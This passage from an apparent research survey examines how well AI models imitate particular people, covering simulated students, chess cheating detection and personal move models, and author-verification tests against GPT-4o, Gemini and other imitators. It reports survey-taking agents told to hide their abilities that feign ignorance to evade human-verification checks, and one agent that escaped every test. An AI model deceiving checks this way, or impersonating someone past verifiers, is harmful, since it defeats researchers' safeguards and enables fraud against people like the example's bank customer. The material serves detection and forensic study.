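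The instructions also differed. "A typical 10-11 year old" doesn't specify an error for the model to make, while Raphael's profile contains a wrong rule, and stronger models should be better at applying such a rule correctly to new numbers. Xu and colleagues' comparison is also biased, because it used cases that GPT-5.3-chat had already failed. Any other model would be expected to do somewhat better on them by luck alone. But that does not explain why GPT-5.5 would beat GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini, since neither of them produced the original failures.

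The studies also measure different things. Balog and Bakken compared a simulated population with a real one but didn't check whether any simulated pupil resembled a particular child. Xu and colleagues checked whether one simulated pupil stuck to its profile, without comparing it with a real child. A simulator could score perfectly on their test and still be unlike any child if the profile describes a pupil who never learns from an explanation, since few real third-graders are like that.

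Someone imitating Ruth is closer to Xu and colleagues' simulators, with a single target and some knowledge of her habits. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) described individual students to two OpenAI models and measured how well each model matched what those students really did. The newer GPT-5.4 matched them better than GPT-4o in English writing, mathematics and, by a small margin, chess. So stronger models probably do imitate weaker people better when the instructions say what the target gets wrong. Giving the strongest models both kinds of instruction on the same questions would settle this, but neither Balog and Bakken nor Xu and colleagues did so.

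Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 answering with no reasoning and with high reasoning effort. High effort slightly reduced the violations when the model saw only the question, but increased them in all three formats that included a conversation. One possible reason for the increase is that the model uses the extra reasoning to solve the problem, so it has already worked out the right answer when it has to produce Raphael's. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

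### Training on real students' answers

Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to train models on students' records instead of describing the students to them. They started from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with four billion parameters, and first trained it on the pooled records of many students, which contain the mistakes that learners have in common. They then made a separate copy for each student and trained it further on that student's own records, 73 for a learner of English and 153 for a mathematics student. Finally, they tested each copy on records it had not seen.

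| Subject | What counts as a match | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English essays, 15 learners | Rate and types of error in the essay | 0.472 | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| Mathematics, 15 students | Choosing the same answer out of four, right or wrong | 0.512 | 0.612 | 0.638 |
| Chess, 30 players | Choosing the same move | 0.216 | 0.232 | 0.515 |

In chess, the training more than doubled the score. Outside chess, the advantage over GPT-5.4 is modest. In mathematics it amounts to about 26 of 990 answers, which is close to what chance could produce. In English, the small model already matched the learners' errors as well as GPT-5.4 did (0.513) before the small model had any training on them. Still, the small model, with four billion parameters, reproduced particular people's mistakes at least as well as a far larger one, using an amount of data that a school or a learning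 app would easily have.

The trained copies performed too well in a different way. Yang and colleagues also wanted simulators to respond to tutoring, so they scored them on how often they moved to the correct answer after an explanation. In mathematics the trained copies did this 92% of the time and GPT-5.4 71% of the time. The test rewarded reaching the right answer, not matching what the student went on to do, so a simulator that learned from every explanation would get full marks. Xu and colleagues count such learning as leakage when it contradicts the pupil's profile. Someone who suspects that a message is not from Ruth could check whether the sender takes correction more readily than she usually does.

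### Reasoning that is too orderly

A model can also have the right amount of knowledge but express it too well. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used 630 remarks from recordings of ten university students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems with tutoring software. Each remark was followed by a step that the software marked right or wrong. The study gave GPT-4.1 the student's previous remark and asked it to continue as a novice would. In a second condition, the prompt also included the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

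The students talked in fragments. After one said only "Two atoms", the model announced that it would lay the problem out step by step and then reconstructed most of the solution. Its remarks were much longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before. Borchers and colleagues measured this closeness by cosine similarity, using embeddings that represent meaning instead of style. The model's continuations were more similar to the preceding context than the students' own were, by 0.22 with little context and by 0.44 with more. The extra context made the model's remarks only slightly more like the students'.

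The model's remarks used a slightly less varied vocabulary than the students' did, whereas Zeng and Nini found that imitations of ordinary people used a more varied vocabulary than the people themselves. An investigator therefore cannot assume that excess polish will show up in the same measurement each time.

Borchers and colleagues also asked the model how likely each student was to get the next step right. The students got about 36% of the steps right, but the model's average estimate was 69% with little context and 83% with more. When asked for a plain yes or no, it came closer, predicting success on 42% and 56% of the steps respectively. In every version, though, it could hardly tell which steps the student would get right. A model that overestimates a student will aim too high even when it is trying to match the student's level.

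The experiment used deliberately minimal prompts that did not describe how novices talk, so it measured the models' default behavior. Ten chemistry students are also a small sample for a general claim, although a second model, WizardLM-2, behaved similarly. Borchers and colleagues expect that models will need training on real recordings to reproduce a novice's thinking.

### Hiding ability in surveys

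Unlike the simulators discussed so far, an AI agent that fills in online surveys for money has a reason to hide that it is an AI. Survey researchers have tried to expose such agents with tasks that are easy for a language model but very hard for most people. They call these tasks reverse shibboleths. The biblical shibboleth was a password that exposed outsiders because they could not pronounce it, whereas these tasks expose agents because the agents can do them.

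Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a survey-taking agent on OpenAI's o4-mini and gave it an invented person's age, education, income and other traits for each run. A prompt of about 500 words told it to behave like that person and to show realistic human limitations. The agent feigned inability on 97.7% of the reverse-shibboleth tasks, which included reciting part of the US constitution and solving a calculus problem, by saying in various ways that it didn't know. Most of its few attempts came when it was imitating someone with a postgraduate degree.

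Westwood had refined the prompt on these questions before he froze it, so they show what the agent can do after some tuning. A quiz on US state capitals is a better test of what it does without such tuning, since he did not use general-knowledge questions to refine the prompt. The agent got 74.8% right overall, which Westwood considers unrealistically high. Its scores did rise sensibly with the invented person's education, from 30.0% for people who had not finished high school to 95.5% for those with a postgraduate degree.

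*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than surviving on a platform that tracks each participant's identity and behaviour over time. It also objects that Westwood has withheld his code, so nobody can independently check his central claims. PNAS, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. The objection about platforms is fair, but it concerns how easily an agent could get onto a platform and doesn't affect Westwood's evidence that a model will hide its skills when told to.

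In a broader test with publicly available materials, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave twelve detection tests to three commercial AI agents and to 211 people who took the survey in person. The agents had basic advice on avoiding detection, including not to reveal superhuman abilities. A reverse shibboleth made up of several parts was still among the five best tests, with more than 40% of the agents failing it, compared with fewer than 2% of the people. Other tests were useless because more than 16% of the people failed them. Without the human comparison group, those failures would have looked like the work of many AI agents.

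Together, the five best tests flagged all of these agents and 2.4% of the people. But a check on typing behaviour already caught all of the agents, so the combined figure doesn't show how much the ability question added. Independent experts then built more agents. The tests caught all six whose designers did not know the questions, but never caught the one whose designer had full access to the tests. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. It would lose money on surveys, but the cost would be small for someone trying to get Ruth's bank to make one transfer.

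### Habit or limit

The results on total scores favour habit as the explanation for the excess. A revised prompt removed most of it in one model, four remembered facts removed most of it in several, and random flipping removed all of it. Yuan and colleagues may be right that a model cannot unknow anything, but Ruth's imitator can write what she would write without unknowing tenancy law.

Their argument is stronger for the pattern of mistakes. They say a valid simulated student must apply a misconception wherever it is relevant, make errors that follow from a stated gap in knowledge and stay the same across similar problems, and perform at the expected level on everything else, without expert shortcuts or random noise. Flipping answers fails all three requirements. The memory-limited pupils failed on questions that real children find easy, and the simulated Raphael gave up his misconception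 mid-conversation. These failures persisted even though the researchers had worked to prevent them, as one would expect if the models' ability to imitate weaker people were limited.

This is probably a limit of current methods rather than a permanent one. *StudentSim* made some progress on individual mistakes by training a small model on real answers. It made the most progress in chess, where it had the most data per person. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) responds to Yuan and colleagues' objection by removing knowledge from the model itself, because a simulator that relies mainly on prompting can drift from novice to expert. An imitator could use either approach, but both need detailed information about what the target does and doesn't know, which for most adults is much harder to obtain than samples of their writing.

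## Chess, where excess strength and personal mistakes are both measured

Yang and colleagues' trained copies did best at chess, where players leave an unusually full record of their decisions. The free site Lichess adds roughly 100 million games a month to its public database, according to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026). Regular players also have an Elo rating, a number that rises when they win and falls when they lose. An engine, a program that searches for the best move, can evaluate every decision. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, told the Los Angeles Times in *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022) that ordinary code on a smartphone can easily beat any human player. A move is scored by how much worse it leaves the player than the engine's choice would have, measured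 in pawns. Someone investigating Ruth's emails has neither an agreed measure of quality like this nor thousands of decisions to apply it to.

### From a rating to an expected score

The International Chess Federation, FIDE, uses a detection system that Regan developed after a cheating dispute at the 2006 world championship match. The system treats each position as a multiple-choice question whose answers are the legal moves. It uses a player's rating and a chess engine's evaluations, with no other information about chess, to predict how likely the player is to choose each move. Regan trained it on slow, in-person games from 2010 to 2019 (*Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, 2024).

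Two settings describe a player. Sensitivity, s, is smaller for players who notice small differences between moves, and consistency, c, is larger for players who avoid big errors. If the best move has probability p₁, a move that costs δ pawns (on Regan's adjusted scale) has probability

p = p₁^E, where E = exp((δ/s)^c)

and the probabilities of all the legal moves add up to 1. Goldowsky, in *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, a 2014 magazine profile of Regan, gives s = 0.082 and c = 0.515 for a rating of 2700, which is a top grandmaster, and s = 0.154 and c = 0.455 for a rating of 1900, a good club player. If only two moves are legal and one of them costs a pawn, the formula gives the grandmaster a 7% chance of playing the worse move and the club player a 16% chance. Their expected errors are therefore 0.07 and 0.16 pawns. Regan has since added a third setting.

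Adding up these probabilities over many positions gives the number of times an honest player should agree with the engine. The z-score is the excess over that number, measured in standard deviations. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write it as

z = (M − Σr) / √(Σr(1 − r))

where r is the predicted chance of agreement in each position and M is the number of times the player did agree. Regan computes a similar score for the size of the player's errors.

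Suppose a player makes 250 moves over nine games. In 125 positions one move stands out, and the system estimates an 80% chance that this player finds it. In the other 125 the choice is harder and the chance is 40%. The expected number of agreements with the engine is 100 + 50 = 150, the variance is 125 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 125 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 50, and the standard deviation is about 7.07. If the player agrees with the engine 175 times, the z-score is (175 − 150)/7.07, or about 3.54. Regan also corrects for dependence between decisions in a game.

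The player in this example agreed with the engine on 70% of moves, but that percentage means little without the prediction to compare it with. During the 2006 match, Veselin Topalov's team accused his opponent, Vladimir Kramnik, of cheating, citing a game in which more than 80% of Kramnik's moves matched the best engine of the time. According to ChessBase, a chess news site, Regan confirmed the figure, but many of those moves were more or less forced, and the match rate on the rest was normal. In 2022, world champion Magnus Carlsen quit a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, which many people took as an accusation of cheating. Niemann had matched the engine on 71% of his moves in that game. Regan told The Spectrum, his university's student newspaper, that the game had been easy to play and that his model had projected 69%.

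### What a high z-score proves

An honest player scores 3.54 or more about once in 5,000 tries. Regan warns that this doesn't make the odds 5,000 to 1 that a player with such a score cheated, because that also depends on how common cheating is. He estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, and between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 online. Even if every cheat scored at least 3.54, the chance that a player with such a score had cheated would be only 33% to 50% in person, but 96% to 99% online. High scores by chance are also more likely in larger tournaments. Among 1,000 honest players, there is about a 74% chance that at least one scores 3 or more.

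Published thresholds differ, partly because they serve different purposes. *Computer move?*, an explainer by the economics consultancy Oxera, gives 4.5 as the threshold for suspicion.

| z-score | Honest players who score at least this | How officials or experts treat it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | about 1 in 160 | Enough for FIDE if there is also evidence from the venue, according to Regan |
| 4 | about 1 in 32,000 | Roughly the level for a flag, according to Turk and Polson |
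| 4.5 | about 1 in 300,000 | The threshold according to Oxera |
| 5 | about 1 in 3.5 million | Regan's proposal in 2014 for acting on statistics alone, according to Goldowsky |

Federations mostly use the score together with other evidence. Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian rated barely 2200, beat four grandmasters at a Croatian tournament in 2012, and Regan calculated a z-score of 5.09 for his moves. The Bulgarian federation suspended him for four months after he also refused to let officials search his shoes. Online platforms can't physically search players. Keren reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, but the big platforms don't publish their methods, so outsiders can't check the error rates.

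The system can flag honest players whose rating is out of date. A teenager who improves quickly plays better than their rating predicts. When the pandemic froze official ratings, Regan had to estimate how much young players had improved. Oxera also cites a 2015 study by David Barnes and Julio Hernandez-Castro, who applied the method to 120,000 games from before 2005, when cheating with an engine was nearly impossible. The method still marked at least 92 players as suspicious.

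Informal versions of the test are less reliable. In 2023 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points out of 46 in online blitz games, and Kramnik, who had once been accused himself, publicly suggested that the streak was too improbable to have been achieved honestly. Turk and Polson call this reasoning the prosecutor's fallacy, because it treats a rare result as proof of guilt. Chess.com produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating.

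### Help on a few moves

If the player in the worked example takes one engine move per game in the harder positions, nine moves are assisted. Without help the player would have matched the engine on 3.6 of them, so the expected excess is 5.4 matches and z rises by about 0.76. More than a fifth of honest players score that high by luck. Yet in Keren's games between engines set to club strength, one well-chosen move from a much stronger engine raised White's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82.

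Part of the problem is that the z-score counts matches but ignores where they occurred. Turk and Polson propose a test that also uses the order of events. Honest players tend to play worse when positions get harder, while somebody who consults an engine at difficult moments plays better just afterwards. They simulated 40-game matches in which a cheat got help with some of the 40 moves in each game. With five or fewer assisted moves per game, their test almost never caught the cheat. It caught 15% of cheats at eight moves, 79% at twelve and practically all at twenty. These figures are probably optimistic, because the simulation built in the pattern the test looks for. Turk and Polson say that passing the test is not evidence of innocence.

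An imitator of Ruth who needs outside skill for one paragraph has the same advantage as the occasional cheat.

### Mistakes that identify a player

Regan's settings describe everyone with the same rating in the same way. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, modelled individuals. They started from Maia, a neural network that predicts the move a human of a given strength will play. They then fine-tuned a separate copy for each of 400 Lichess players, using 80% of that player's games. The players were rated between 1000 and 2000 and had each played at least 20,000 games. After each side's first five moves, which people often repeat from memory, the personal copies predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more of their player's moves than the best-matching general Maia did. That is close to the gap between Maia and ordinary engines not designed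 to play like humans.

To identify a player, researchers ran 100 of the player's games through all 400 copies and picked the copy that predicted the most moves correctly. This method was right 98.3% of the time. A small edge in accuracy is enough because it adds up with every move. Over 3,000 moves, a copy that is right 55% of the time should predict about 1,650 correctly and one that is right 50% of the time about 1,500, while chance typically shifts each total by only about 27.

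The researchers then repeated the test using only blunders, the roughly 35% of moves that cut a player's chance of winning by more than 10%. Accuracy was 98.9%, an improvement of two or three players out of 400, which is weak evidence that blunders are more distinctive than good moves. Still, blunders alone worked as well as the whole game. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on how much each player's moves had worsened their position, without telling it which moves they were. Its accuracy peaked at 1.4%, compared with 0.25% for guessing. Players were therefore much easier to identify from which mistakes they made than from how large those mistakes were.

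The same group had already built a network purely to identify players, described in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2021). The network turned each game into a list of numbers, much like a style embedding. The group then averaged the lists from 100 disputed games and compared the result with the average from 100 known games by each candidate.

| Candidates | Method | Disputed games | Moves used | Correct name |
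|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 amateurs | Personal copies | 100 | All | 98.3% |
| 400 amateurs | Personal copies | 100 | Blunders | 98.9% |
| 400 amateurs | Personal copies | 10 | All | 86% |
| 400 amateurs | Personal copies | 100 | From about move 15 | 55% |
| 400 amateurs | Identification network | 100 | From about move 15 | 95% |
| 2,844 amateurs | Identification network | 100 | All | 98% |
| 2,844 amateurs | Identification network | 100 | From about move 15 | 86% |
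| 41,184 amateurs | Identification network | 100 | From about move 15 | 54% |
| 2,157 top online players | Identification network | 100 | From about move 15 | 31% |

Much of the success comes from openings, which players learn by heart. The figure for top players may be low partly because the network was trained only on amateur games. Another possible explanation is that the best players make fewer personal mistakes and more often choose the same strong moves.

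A reference sample can mislead if it comes from a different context. When the researchers split a player's games as White by whether the games opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two sets were, on average, as far apart as the games of different people. For the same reason, a person's emails are a poor guide to their text messages.

### The same signature in an imitator's hands

The personal copies identify a player by predicting that player's next move, so they can also play in the player's place. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn in the 2022 paper that cheats could use them to get past detection. A copy that makes its target's mistakes plays at roughly the target's strength. Regan's test detects only excess strength, so it should flag nothing even if a machine chose every move. The identification test could also fail, because it picks the best match from a list of people.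 An imitator trained on the target's games is not on that list and would probably match the target better than anyone who is.

The 2022 method for making personal copies needed about 5,000 games per player, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. With 1,000 games, the copies did worse than the general model. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reduced the requirement to about 20 games. Its method first trains a model on many players with long records, then starts training for a new person from a blend of the players in that group who most resemble them. With 20 games, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. A network from the same system, also given about 20 games, could pick the right player out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy, although these players were all from its training group.

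### How close the copies come

Even the real player would not reach a 100% success rate, because people don't always play the same move in the same position. A fairer test of a copy with a 53% success rate is whether it differs from the player by more than the player differs from game to game.

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) compares models with 16 champions and other leading players, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the kinds of move each one made. On average, a champion's own unseen games had a divergence of 0.046 from the games used for training. The divergence was 0.159 for the general model, 0.141 for a copy tuned to the champion, and 0.101 for a tuned copy that also looked ahead a little. The smallest divergence between two different champions was also 0.101, so the best copies were typically about as far from their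 targets as the two most similar champions were from each other. Looking ahead also reduced the rate at which the copy predicted the exact move from 45.5% to 26.3%. Sogliuzzo and colleagues caution that some of the improvement in divergence may be a side effect of smoothing.

*Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) trained ten small language models that read chess games as text, each on the games of a different grandmaster. On average, a model predicted 48.3% of its own grandmaster's moves, and the other nine models averaged 46.6% on the same moves. For nine of the ten grandmasters, their own model gave their moves the highest probability. But the models made an illegal move in 13% to 22% of their games against an engine, which hardly any grandmaster would do. A program can easily filter out illegal moves.

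In the most demanding test, *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) held back all 1,609 games that eight elite players had played among themselves, trained a model of each player on games against other opponents, and had the models play each other. Under both training methods, each player's own model ranked first at predicting their unseen moves. On average, though, the personal models gave the real move a probability less than 1% higher than a general model of elite play did. With one of the methods, the gap between the correct player's model and the other players' models was about 0.02 per move in log probability. If moves were independent, a 40-move game would be only about 2.3 times more probable under the correct player's model, but ten such games would be about 3,600 times more probable.

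The total variation distance between openings in the simulated and real games fell from 0.55 with general models to 0.44 with the better personal method. Even perfect models would show a distance of about 0.32 by chance in samples of that size. The correct pairing of models with people gave the closest match among all 40,320 possible pairings, so the models had learned something about each person. The distance for match results fell less, from 0.164 to 0.150, and only with the other personal method. Chance would give 0.107. The simulated players also never resign or agree to a draw.

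Copies of amateurs seem to be better than copies of elite players. They improve on a general model by 4 to 5 points, compared with half a point to 2 points for copies of elite players. Ordinary people have more distinctive errors to copy, and impersonators of private individuals will mostly be copying ordinary people.

### What carries over to writing

Regan's test for excess strength does not transfer to prose, because no engine can name the best next sentence and no rating predicts how often Ruth should find it. A similar test is possible only where a message contains answers that are right or wrong, such as arithmetic, facts or computer code, and the investigator still needs to know how hard each answer is for people at Ruth's level.

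Personal models transfer more easily to writing because they don't require a measure of quality. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, as Maia does for every move, so an investigator can check whether a model trained on Ruth's messages gives a disputed message a higher probability than a general model does. Tang and colleagues tried their two-stage training on writers, using 100 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, as the group with long records. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words the author wrote. With 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per new author, perplexity was 16.5, compared with 16.8 for one-stage training. The improvement was less than 2%, and books are a poor substitute for emails as test data.

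Prose is also harder to compare than chess. Every chess game starts from the same position, and a player usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a writer's words depend on the subject and the reader. Many words, like Kramnik's forced moves, don't help identify the writer. For example, almost everyone writes "to" after "looking forward". A 200-word email may contain only a handful of real choices, whereas the chess studies reached their best results with 100 games.

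The chess results suggest how to treat errors in writing. Counting Ruth's spelling mistakes is like adding up how much a player's blunders worsen their positions, and it probably wouldn't distinguish her from many people. Which words she misspells, and how, should be much more informative. But the most regular habits are also the easiest for an imitator to learn. Hanna's copies improved most on openings, which correspond to the greeting and first line of an email.

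## Experiments with author verification software

Author verification software checks whether a particular person wrote a text, much as the personal chess models could be used to identify a player from their moves. Researchers have tried it on AI imitations of ordinary people, with results ranging from nearly every imitation failing to nearly every one passing. Much of this variation comes from how the software works and what the researchers asked the imitator to write about.

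### How two verifiers reach a verdict

Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, designed LambdaG so that an analyst can inspect every step. The program first masks the topic, which turns "I'll ring the office, if that's ok" into something like "I'll VERB the NOUN, if that's ADJECTIVE". From the target's masked texts it builds a model that gives the probability of each item (a word, label or punctuation mark) after up to nine earlier items in the sentence. It also builds 100 comparison models from other people's sentences, each from a random sample as large as the target's. The score of a disputed text is

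score = Σ ln(p_target / p_other)

where the sum runs over every item in the text and each logarithm is an average over the 100 comparison models.

Suppose that, after "the NOUN", Ruth's model gives a comma a probability of 0.12 and the other models give it 0.04. The comma adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the score. If the next word is half as probable under Ruth's model as under the others, that word subtracts about 0.7. Because the score is a sum, an analyst can colour each word by its contribution and show a court which habits produced the result.

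The raw sum is a poor likelihood ratio, though. Nini and colleagues checked it with a measure called Cllr, which is 0 for perfect likelihood ratios, about 1 for useless ones and higher for misleading ones. On one of their twelve collections, emails from the American energy company Enron, the raw sums had a Cllr of 3.63. Nini and colleagues then used pairs of texts with known authorship to fit a curve that converts each raw sum into a likelihood ratio. This step, called calibration, lowered the Cllr to 0.43. After calibration, a log-likelihood ratio above 0 favours the target, one below 0 favours somebody else, and one near 0 favours neither.

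LUAR, the network that did best in Gupta and Ishihara's comparison, describes any collection of texts with 512 numbers rather than a list of features that anyone could inspect. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, trained it on batches of 256 text collections, two by each of 128 people. Each step adjusted the network to bring its descriptions of collections by the same person closer together and push those of collections by different people apart. A verifier accepts a disputed text if the cosine distance between its description and that of the target's texts is below a cut-off.

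That training doesn't stop the network from using the subject of a text to identify its author. If somebody reviews only kitchen equipment, the word "oven" helps to identify them as much as their use of commas does. Partly for this reason, LUAR can lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. A version trained on Amazon reviews put the right person among its top eight guesses for 83% of Amazon reviewers but only 24% of Reddit users. The version trained on Reddit, where people write about a wider range of topics, did better on unfamiliar text, reaching 69% on Amazon reviewers.

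Nini and colleagues compared LambdaG with LUAR, which they trained further on each collection, once with the original words and once with the topic masked.

| Texts | LambdaG | LUAR, original words | LUAR, topic masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 90.6% | 71.9% | 75.0% |
| Chat logs | 95.5% | 95.2% | 89.4% |
| Forum posts, each author on different topics | 87.3% | 61.4% | 68.0% |
| News articles | 70.5% | 81.2% | 58.3% |

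The figures are the percentage of correct verdicts, and guessing would score 50%. LUAR's accuracy fell 23 points on news articles when the topic was masked, and it was poor on unmasked forum posts where the topic gave no clue to authorship. Masking does not completely solve the problem, because topic also affects grammar. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, call separating style from content "possibly insurmountable".

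### GPT-4o against six verifiers

Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o imitate Enron employees, people who had donated their text messages to researchers, and British Twitter users. For each of the three collections they chose one text by somebody else and told the model to rewrite it in the style of each target, with samples of the target's writing in the prompt. They tried four kinds of prompt:

- a single sentence asking for the rewrite
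- a request that the model first write its own instructions from the samples
- the role of an expert mimic, with a checklist that included punctuation, rare words and misspellings
- a longer procedure in which the model drafted three plans, voted for one, wrote five versions and voted again

Six verifiers then evaluated the results: LambdaG, three neural networks (LUAR, STAR and AdHominem), and two older methods (the impostors method and n-gram tracing). The impostors method checks whether the disputed text is more like the target's writing than like that of many other people. N-gram tracing lists every run of nine characters in each text and calculates how much the lists overlap.

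The calibrated ratios were mostly negative for all three collections and all four prompts, so the verifiers generally attributed the imitations to someone other than the person imitated. STAR did so most strongly. AdHominem's ratios were often close to zero, which is inconclusive. The elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage over the single-sentence prompt.

Some verifiers rejected the imitations more often than they rejected genuine texts by other people. The difference was largest on the emails, where the rejection rate for imitations was 69% higher with LUAR and 40% higher with n-gram tracing. These are relative increases, and a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, so LUAR can have rejected at most about 59% of the genuine emails by other employees. LUAR performs poorly on Enron emails, which explains part of the difference. LambdaG and the impostors method rejected imitations slightly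 less often than genuine texts by others. GPT-4o had probably picked up some of each target's grammar, but far too little to pass as the target.

The design made imitation harder by using GPT-4o, which was already an old model by 2026, and by making every imitation in a collection a rewrite of one stranger's text. The rewrites kept that stranger's subject matter and perhaps some of the phrasing, which makes a content-sensitive verifier more likely to reject them.

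### Too varied to be one person

Zeng and Nini looked for a cause in the imitations' vocabulary. They cut all the texts to the same length, because longer texts repeat more, and took three measurements. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Entropy measures how hard it is to guess a word picked at random from the text. It is 4 bits if the text uses 16 words equally often and 5 bits if it uses 32. The third is the size of the text after compression, which is smaller for repetitive text. The imitations scored higher than the target's own writing on all three measurements in emails, text messages and tweets.

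N-gram tracing relies on people repeating themselves. Someone who has opened a hundred emails with "just a quick one" will probably do so again. If an AI uses a new phrase each time, its imitations share fewer runs of characters with the target's known texts, even if the target could have used every phrase.

The explanation is plausible, but Zeng and Nini did not test it by reducing the variety of the imitations and running the verifiers again. They also left the model's sampling settings, which directly affect variety, at their defaults, and an imitator could easily change them. Some of the variety may have come from the text the model was rewriting.

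Zeng and Nini suggest that the LUAR and STAR networks may be detecting machine-made text without having been trained to. A rejection would then be weaker evidence about who wrote a message, because the verifier might also reject one that Ruth wrote herself and had a chatbot tidy up.

The pattern is different when researchers pool many imitations. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had three models write poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, was 0.115 across 300 real Whitman poems and between 0.054 and 0.102 across 300 imitations, depending on the model. It was 0.090 for 3,000 real Trump tweets and between 0.011 and 0.028 for the imitations. The generated tweets covered only economics and healthcare, which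 probably accounts for part of that gap, but the imitation poems used the topics of the real ones.

These results are compatible with Zeng and Nini's. A model can use a wide vocabulary within each message but repeat the same words across messages, because its word choices follow the same tendencies each time. Alsadhan's models also had no samples of the target's writing. An investigator with a batch of disputed messages should therefore measure variety both within each message and across the batch. Each of Ruth's own messages is likely to be more repetitive than an imitator's, but her messages as a group are likely to be more varied.

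### Newer models and the copying check

Gupta and Ishihara tested six models that were current in January 2026. From the 2,144 Amazon reviewers in their comparison of networks, they chose the 100 whose reviews were most alike in style. They took six reviews by each person and split them into two groups of three, about 2,100 words per group. They gave each model one group at a time and had it write a review of 600 to 900 words about a kind of product the group did not cover. They used a simple prompt to learn the style and write the review, and a more detailed one that mentioned sentence rhythm, vocabulary and tone and included an instruction not to copy sentences or phrases. Each model wrote 400 texts, for a total of 2,400.

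The verifier was LUAR, with a distance cut-off of about 0.26, which best separated same-author from different-author pairs of real reviews. It accepted 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations, 2.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's, 1.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's and none from the other three models. Two real reviews by one person were on average 0.20 apart, and reviews by two different people were 0.37 apart. The average distance between an imitation and the target's reviews was 0.30 for Gemini and 0.38 for Claude. The other four models averaged about 0.45 or more, so their imitations were further from the target than another person's reviews would typically be.

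Gemini no longer seemed to be by far the best mimic after Gupta and Ishihara checked for copying. They searched each imitation for sentences from the reviews in its prompt. For comparison, they counted how many sentences in one of two groups of a person's real reviews reappeared in the other.

| Writer | Accepted, simple prompt | Accepted, detailed prompt | Exact sentence matches, simple prompt | Exact sentence matches, detailed prompt |
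|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| The reviewers themselves | | | 58 | |

Gemini reused nearly four whole sentences per review, and telling it not to copy barely changed that. It also adapted sentences to the new product. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers".

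Gupta and Ishihara measured such near-copies with the Jaccard score, which is the number of three-word runs that two sentences share divided by the total number of distinct runs in both. The Fitbit pair shares five of ten runs, so it scores 0.5. They took each reviewer's highest score and averaged these across reviewers. The average was about 0.9 for Gemini, 0.33 for the real people, and below 0.3 for every other model.

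A sentence copied from the target is the closest match a style verifier can find, and the match is in a sense correct, because the target did write the sentence. A style check alone therefore cannot distinguish someone who has learned Ruth's habits from someone who has pasted in her old emails. A search for shared sentences can, if the investigator has the emails the imitator copied. The search takes almost no effort and should accompany any style comparison.

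Shared sentences are much weaker evidence of authorship when an imitator may have the target's letters. The almost identical sentences in the Unabomber case were good evidence because hardly anyone else had seen Theodore Kaczynski's letters. People also repeat themselves, as the 58 matches show, so it is more useful to compare a text's rate of reuse with the target's own. In this experiment, a rate far above the target's pointed to Gemini, and a rate below it was typical of the other models.

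Gupta and Ishihara conclude that copying largely explains Gemini's success, and the evidence supports this, although they did not remeasure the distances with the copied sentences removed. Grok's results also support it. Under the detailed prompt, Grok's exact matches fell from 38 to 2, its average distance from the target rose from 0.45 to 0.53, and LUAR no longer accepted any of its reviews. Claude copied less than the reviewers did, so its 2.5% may be a better measure of how well imitation worked without copying. Even that may be no better than chance, because some genuine reviews by other people would also fall below the cut-off.

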